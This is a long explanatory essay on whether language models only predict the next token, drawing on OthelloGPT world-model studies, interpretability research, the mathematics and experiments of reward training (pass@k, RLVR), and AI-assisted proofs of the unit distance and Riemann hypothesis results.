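Bender and Koller's octopus has to work out what is happening on islands it cannot see. Researchers have given small networks a similar task using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board and can't be worked out from any simple feature of the previous move.

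*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a GPT-style network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or the board, and Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network still learned to produce legal moves when the researchers withheld all games that began with a certain move, about a quarter of the possibilities.

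The network turned out to encode the state of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black or white. The researchers could edit this internal board by adding or subtracting vectors, and so control which moves the network produced. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* illustrates the test with a crow that calls out legal moves. If someone rearranges the position and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be keeping track of the board.

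*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the network arrives at this board by combining many narrow rules instead of learning one general procedure. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a particular square, and the two squares beside it are occupied, the discs on those two squares now belong to that player. *Emergent Linear Representations* also mentions signs that the network may use several circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game.

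Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. All of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and the board features they learned were very similar. This is good evidence that such networks encode the board, but it doesn't show how they compute it. The two sides may both be right, since a network can have an internal board that controls its moves and still update it with hundreds of local rules. Such a network should be least reliable in positions that its rules handle badly.

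The result counts against the parrots paper's claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, at least for a very small world. It is weaker evidence against the octopus argument, in which the telegraph messages don't determine what a coconut looks like. A list of Othello moves fully determines where every disc is, so the network's training data contained the information it needed.

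### Memorised text and shortcuts

The critics also have good evidence that models store some of their training text word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages verbatim, including people's names and phone numbers. Memorised text can also appear where it doesn't belong, as when GPT-4 answered a cipher with text from *Hamlet*.

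Another mechanism that resembles autocomplete copies patterns from earlier in the same text. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, parts of the network called induction heads find the word that followed "Aunt" the first time and make "Sally" more likely to come next. This doesn't require a stored link between the two words, so it can work with a name the model has never seen.

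A language model can do well on reasoning problems by using statistical shortcuts that fail when the problems change. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Honghua Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older language model, to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. It scored almost perfectly on new puzzles generated in the same way. Its accuracy fell on puzzles from the same range that a different program had generated, and on the harder ones it was close to guessing. BERT had learned to use statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a puzzle. A statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules, but the number of rules doesn't prove that it does.

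In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in larger models. When they changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding a relevant-sounding but useless detail lowered it by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for o1-preview. These models are now old, and the test examined only their answers, not how they computed them. Still, changing the names would not affect someone who applied a general method correctly.

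These findings are compatible with the Dallas experiment, in which one model used both a shortcut and a two-step route to answer the same question. Finding one route in a network doesn't rule out the other.

### Silent words in newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) described a different way to look inside its newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either now or later in the text. The calculation averages the effect of small changes in a vector:

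$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The researchers average over a thousand texts to find patterns that generally lead to a word. These patterns make up a space they call the J-space. Only a few dozen are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the network's activity.

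The new method gives results much like those on Haiku. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and a pattern for "spider" appears as it computes the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Replacing a planned rhyme word changed the whole line.

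The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before. But its performance on multi-step problems dropped to almost zero, and it wrote worse summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller, intact model.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This suggests that "autocomplete" fairly describes much of what these networks do, but not the small part they need for multi-step reasoning. Anthropic also found that part in a model that had only been pretrained,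 so training by reward didn't create it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the basic version of the tool misses concepts that take more than one token to write and captures the underlying structure only approximately.

### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes. A few sound examples can refute the claim that models only follow word associations, but they can't show how often models do more. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models or narrow tasks. According to Neuronpedia, researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the circuit-tracing method.

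Even a successful analysis leaves much unexplained. The features for Haiku reproduced the model's internal outputs with about 22% error on a standard measure. When the researchers replaced all the processing steps in a smaller test model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the features' outputs and the model's, but nobody can interpret these terms. When Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, nearly everything the analysis found on the garbled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

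The method also takes the attention steps as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moves information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, and it chose B, 1945. Their analysis traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

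Reasoning-trained models are even harder to study, because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that tracing the full circuits behind a long reasoning trace takes a lot of computation. For models that write shorter reasoning, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites some evidence from Dutta and colleagues that the model also works on the problem by a shortcut while it follows the written steps, and that the two routes merge in the later layers.

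## How training by reward changes a model

Piper and the reader who called every language model a next-token predictor disagree about how much post-training changes a model. To judge between them, we need to know what each kind of post-training rewards and whether it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### From example answers to checked answers

Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee in December 2024 that base models are "mostly autocomplete models". Lambert then described three stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

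Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining objective but applies it to example answers to users' requests. This makes the model more likely to produce similar answers, with similar style and phrasing. If many of the examples begin with "sure, I'm happy to help", many of the model's answers will too.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each new answer a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score applies to the whole answer, whereas pretraining penalises each token separately. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of explaining opportunity cost in economics. There is no single correct explanation, so the reward model has to score answers on qualities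 such as clarity and completeness. It learns what people prefer, which can differ from what is true or clever. Lambert told Lee that enough of this tuning can make people like a less intelligent model as much as a better one.

When an answer can be checked, a program can supply the score. If the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, it writes out its steps and a final answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Nobody scores the steps, so training makes whatever led to 77 more likely, including a mistake that happened to cancel out. For code, the program runs tests. Lambert notes that developers may go through the same problems hundreds or thousands of times in this kind of training, compared with once or twice in instruction tuning. Most of the training that distinguishes reasoning-trained models from other models is of this kind.

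### The formula for reward with a penalty

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Write $p_0(y)$ for the starting model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, p(y) for the new probability and r(y) for the reward. Training then looks for the probabilities that make this as large as possible:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

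The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) has to be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives a standard result:

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

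Suppose a starting model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.60, the right one with probability 0.30 and "I don't know" with probability 0.10. Only the right answer earns a reward, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the right answer's probability by exp(2), or about 7.4, then rescales all three probabilities so they add up to 1.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Before rescaling | New probability |
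|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Right | 0.30 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The probability of the right answer rises only to 0.76 because of the penalty for drifting. A model that always gave the right answer would get the full reward of 1 but lose 0.60 to the penalty, so it would score 0.40, compared with about 0.54 for the probabilities in the table. "I don't know" becomes rarer because it gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer, which helps explain how models come to guess.

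### What the formula gives each side

The example supports Piper's view that today's assistants no longer simply predict text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, makes the same case in *AI isn't "just predicting the next word" anymore*. Suppose the old probabilities matched the training text exactly, so that people write the wrong answer 60% of the time. The new model's probability for that answer, 0.21, is then not an estimate of how often people write it. The model has become worse at predicting that text, since its average penalty on it rises from 0.90 to 1.37. It is therefore wrong to explain the new model's answer as what usually comes next.

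Piper also points out that an assistant will write surprising text on request, which seems odd for a machine that can only produce likely words. This is a weaker point because a request for surprising text makes such text the likely continuation, so a good enough base model could do the same.

The critics can use the formula too, because it only multiplies the old probabilities. An answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, whatever its reward. Answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions, so the wrong answer is still six times as likely as "I don't know". On this view, rewards only change how likely the model is to write things it could already write. The reader who replied to Piper in The Argument says that almost all the information in a language model is in the base model, while Piper says that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes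 from the later work. Both could be right if pretraining supplies abilities that a model seldom uses until later training makes it use them.

No answer starts with a probability of exactly zero, though, because the last step of a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. If the right answer starts at one in a million, a β of 0.5 raises its probability to only about seven in a million, but a β of 0.05 raises it to 0.998. "Only shifting the distribution" describes both cases, but most people would say the model had learned something in the second.

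In practice, training can reward only answers the model produces. With eight attempts per round, a one-in-a-million answer would turn up about once in 125,000 rounds. GRPO, a widely used training method, scores each attempt at a problem by subtracting the average reward of all the attempts from its reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

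Another reason the formula is only a guide to real training is that many developers now leave out the penalty, which amounts to setting β to zero. We also can't infer what a network computes from a change in its objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with a monk who takes a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. We need experiments to find out what reward training adds.

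### Giving both models hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the critics' reply by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If reward training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get, but if it only selects among abilities the starting model already has, the starting model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

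In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models solved more problems than their starting models on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a science and mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

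Yue and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those.

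A model with hundreds of attempts might solve an AIME problem by chance, because the answer is always a whole number below 1,000. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics questions that the base model solved, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The results were the same for code, where it is nearly impossible to pass a set of tests by guessing.

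The experiment is good evidence that this training mostly selects among answers the base model could already produce. But solving a problem once in 256 attempts shows only limited ability, particularly since someone using the base model couldn't tell which of the 256 answers was right. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would contain a solution. Whether the base model could already solve a problem is therefore a matter of degree, and their result is meaningful because they used realistic numbers of attempts.

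Part of the improvement on a single attempt is in formatting rather than reasoning. The base models saw no worked examples in their prompts and often wrote badly formatted answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short period of reward training mainly taught the format. Another 2,000 steps improved the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that was lenient about format. The same paper looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong and its trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

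Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, with results that are awkward for both sides. In distillation, a small model learns to predict the text of reasoning traces from a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Ordinary next-token prediction on better text therefore widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reward training, which is supposed to take models beyond prediction, narrowed it.

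### Later evidence for selection

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found a similar result across a range of trained models. Within the number of attempts they allowed, more questions had a verified solution only before training than only after it.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from on mathematics and physics problems. The starting models already wrote long reasoning traces, and Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem and a fixed token limit. At limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished before reaching the limit. On problems where training had helped most at the tighter limit, the starting model's score rose from 44% to 80% when it had 64,000 tokens, above the trained model's 68% at the tighter limit. When the starting models had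 enough tokens to begin with, the trained models were right more often, but on problems that the starting models could also solve.

Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points in any of Yang's four sets. Even this may be too high, because when Yang checked 144 physics problems that seemed to be of this kind, only 3.5% were confirmed by further attempts or a reading of the solutions. Yang's main physics set was biased towards finding few such problems, since it contained only problems that another starting model could sometimes solve, but one of the four sets consisted of 671 unfiltered problems.

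Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a model with about a billion parameters at 13 points during its training. They trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal state, and these worked no better at the end of the model's training than at the beginning. They conclude that training taught the model to give its best reasoning first but did not improve that reasoning. However, the model's accuracy on a first attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had found a decrease.

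### From no solutions to nearly all of them

The best evidence against pure selection comes from problems that researchers designed so that the starting model would fail. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. They invented a programming language for the factories, so no model's training text could have contained a solution written in it. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and solved none of them.

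Training with a reward only for complete solutions did not improve the model, since every attempt scored 0. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. This helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then suddenly rose. By the end, the model solved essentially all the test problems.

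A rise from 0% to 100% is hard to describe as picking out answers the model already gave. Still, the researchers had to supply the partial credit that led the model to its first successes, and many real problems offer no way to give partial credit. In related tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

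In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small network from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the ordinary method of applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the network needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

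The pretrained network solved no problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but after reward training it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. They saw the network first get better at single rules and only later combine them into valid shortcuts that it used repeatedly.

They also tried a method closer to prediction, in which the network learned to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first but then stalled. A successful attempt can include an invalid step, and imitation copies that step too. Unlike imitation, reward training compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes steps that are common in failures less likely.

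The same thing happened when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions fitted within the length limit, but hardly any of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of increasing length. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that it had never needed in training. These problems were hard because of the length limit, and the starting model already knew the individual steps. So the experiment shows that reward training can build new procedures out of known steps, but not that it can teach a model something it had no basis for.

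### How selection can produce something new

These results don't contradict the formula. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.1, the whole solution has a probability of one in ten billion, so in practice it never appears. If practice on easier problems, where the model sometimes succeeds, raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.35. Training only made existing possibilities more likely, but the model can now solve a problem that in practice it would never have solved before. The formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately, while the network uses the same adjustable numbers for every problem.

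Researchers still disagree about how much a model must already know for reward training to teach it new skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learn new skills from reward training by combining ones they have. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Its models could solve single problems in a type of arithmetic, and the goal was to solve chains of three to five, where each answer feeds into the next. Reward training worked well if the model had first seen examples of chains of two, but brought no improvement otherwise. Abdulsalam and colleagues' small network developed shortcuts only if its pretraining text had included runs of several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered through the text was not enough.

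The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training concentrates on answers that already work, which can narrow the range of problems a model solves, and that prolonged training can make rarer answers more likely. This would fit how long the Manufactoria model trained before it improved. In Yue and colleagues' run, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was still falling after 450 steps, and they left open whether much longer training would reverse the decline.

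The kind of task may matter too. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reward to train a model to use a search tool on questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, such as the nationality of a certain film's director. Given 64 attempts at each question, the model solved 77 out of 100 before training and 81 after. It gained five and lost one, a split that would come up by chance about one time in five. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training, it gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert searches for the same questions solved 73. It missed nine that the reward-trained model solved, and solved one that the reward-trained model missed.

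*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, whose best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16. But Yue and colleagues' starting models often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up, so 16 attempts are too few to rule out selection.

All these experiments are small compared with the training of commercial reasoning models, including those that have produced new mathematics. Yue and colleagues' own runs used 2,000 problems, while Lambert cited an estimate of about 10 million for OpenAI's o1. Lambert also told Lee that post-training might grow from 1–5% of a developer's computing to about 40%. Outsiders can't repeat the test on o1 because OpenAI hasn't released the model it started from.

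## What reasoning-trained models achieve and where they fail

If a language model only continues text with statistically likely words, it should do best on problems whose solutions, or similar ones, are common in its training text. It should do worse as problems get rarer and solutions get longer, and it should almost never solve a problem that people have failed to solve. Askitas similarly predicted that language models would fail on anything truly new. Two mathematical results from 2026 are the best test of that prediction so far.

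### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 other grid points at a distance of √65, compared with four at a distance of 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns each distance of √65 into 1, which gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow better choices than 65, and the best ones give about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where c is a constant.

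As n grows, so does log log n, so this exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the same would happen with any arrangement of points, and most experts believed him. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

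Erdős's grid corresponds to the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers. The model replaced these with number systems that need more and more coordinates. Each system forms a grid in a high-dimensional space, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives the points. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the argument. With f pairs of coordinates, there are at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ unit distances, counting each pair of points twice. A and B don't depend on f, and B is larger than A. The number of unit distances is therefore at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, a fixed exponent greater than 1. If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02.

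The hard part is to find number systems whose grids stay dense enough while containing many elements of length 1. The proof relies on a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich about infinite towers of number systems, and on a counting argument similar to one Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose.

Sawin explains that people missed this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take more and more points from it. Every system gives the same bound this way, so people had no obvious reason to try a series of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the commentary, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems with a limited number of coordinates. He had thought of letting that number increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

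According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, another OpenAI system, to improve the presentation. Sawin (2026) notes in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Outside mathematicians later checked it too.

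### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. We can estimate the number of primes up to n by treating each whole number x as prime with probability 1/ln x. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by no more than about √n, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is too high by only 38,263, while √n is a million. Counting can't cover every n, so mathematicians wanted a proof.

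An equivalent statement is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove this and failed. But it raised the share of these zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. It is 17.4 million lines long, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, and this check doesn't depend on how the proof was found.

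The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Finally, Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

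*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter version, with about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the compact edition, and all six accepted it.

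The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis adapts a method by Stepanov that uses polynomials with repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate a repeated zero with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge guided the work, which by his timeline ran from 6 October to 16 November. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and when he released the code, nobody, including him, could explain the whole proof.

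The two results complement each other as evidence. OpenAI's model worked alone, but it used known tools on a problem that most people had approached from the wrong side. The Riemann proof is a far greater achievement, but an expert steered it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wonders how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, and suspects both contributed.

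Either result alone refutes the prediction that language models can't settle open questions. One might object that AI companies try many problems and publicise the few that happen to suit their models. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

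### Approximate retrieval

The best sceptical explanation of these successes comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. He accepts the results and calls these "wondrous times". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he proposes that reasoning-trained models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his account, a model is trained on a vast number of written solutions. Given a new problem, it produces steps similar to those in the solutions and combines them into a plausible answer.

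On this view, the reasoning trace gives the model context that makes a useful continuation more likely, much as people mutter related words to jog their memory, rather than recording an argument. Kambhampati thinks the exact words hardly matter, partly because a model can often do just as well with an altered trace.

His explanation also accounts for why models have improved most in mathematics and programming. In these fields a program can score the answers, so training can reward the sequences of steps that work. The model doesn't have to learn a general method of reasoning if it has enough examples and a reliable signal about which combinations of steps succeed. Many products also use ordinary software to check the model's output and have the model try again if the check fails.

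Marcus, who had called GPT-3 an autocomplete system, raised a related doubt in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. He argued that because OpenAI had not disclosed its methods, nobody could tell whether the model's ability extends beyond fields where answers can be verified. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there were 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Heavy human guidance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't resolve Marcus's doubt. A model could need very little help with a proof because its developers had trained it on an enormous number of checked proofs, and that training might not improve its judgement much in history or business.

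The unit distance proof gives Kambhampati's explanation some support. Alon and colleagues trace the proof's crucial ideas to earlier papers, and Wood complains that the model's write-up didn't properly cite closely related work. Thomas Bloom says he was less surprised once he learned that the proof was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own construction. Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's.

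There is also evidence that other models could find the main ideas. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem after OpenAI's announcement, with internet access disabled. The system worked for 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. It could not have looked up the answer online, but the result is consistent with both sides' views, since two models could reach the same structure either by retrieving from the same literature or by reasoning soundly about the problem.

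Other details are harder to explain as retrieval. Tsimerman notes that anyone attempting this construction has to make several choices, such as how large the primes should be and how large a region to take points from. He calls the construction intimidating to carry out even for someone who knows how it works, although Alon and colleagues later found that the choice of primes hardly matters. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning trace and reports that the model ran quickly through a vast array of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the trace. Shankar concludes that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model had no help from a Lean checker.

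Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. This was an enormous job, but people had already written that argument down, whereas nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There, Claude could have retrieved at most the parts.

### What would tell retrieval from reasoning

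"Approximate retrieval" can be stretched to cover almost anything, because every proof, including every human proof, combines steps that resemble those in earlier proofs. The idea is testable only if it predicts that there are some proofs a model can't produce.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests, in the commentary by Alon and colleagues, how one might measure this. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof, encoded as k binary digits. The difficulty of the proof is then roughly

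$$2^k + t$$

where t is the time the expert needs once they have the hints. The first term is there because an expert without hints could try every possible series. With 10 digits there are 1,024 to try, and with 40 there are about a trillion. A system that knows the whole literature and never tires could find proofs with short hints by persistence, but proofs with long ones would require some better way of choosing what to try.

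Gowers thinks the hints needed for the unit distance result would be fairly short. The first is to look for a counterexample. This takes one binary digit to state, but it is more informative than that because almost nobody expected a counterexample to exist. Another is to try number systems with more and more coordinates while keeping the primes small. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s breakthrough on a related problem would have needed much longer hints because it used several surprising ideas. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof. But he saw no clear sign that models search less efficiently than people, and he expected them soon to solve problems in ways that would be hard to explain away.

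The Riemann hypothesis looks like such a problem. Generations of experts knew the literature and wanted the answer, so neither neglect nor a wrong guess about the truth explains why it stayed open. Still, nobody can say how long the hints would have to be until people understand the proof, and Alpöge supplied some of them himself. Persiflage borrows an analogy from Daniel Litt in which Alpöge found a book in a library of all possible books and took it off the shelf. In such a library, though, almost every book is nonsense, and finding the right one is the whole difficulty. (Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the wording made Alpöge sound too passive.)

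Another test is to give a model a procedure and see whether it can apply the procedure to cases of any length, just as longer sums distinguish an adding program from a lookup table. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not." Researchers at Apple tried such a test in 2025.

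### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks. The researchers gave each model 25 tries at every puzzle and checked its solutions move by move with a simulator.

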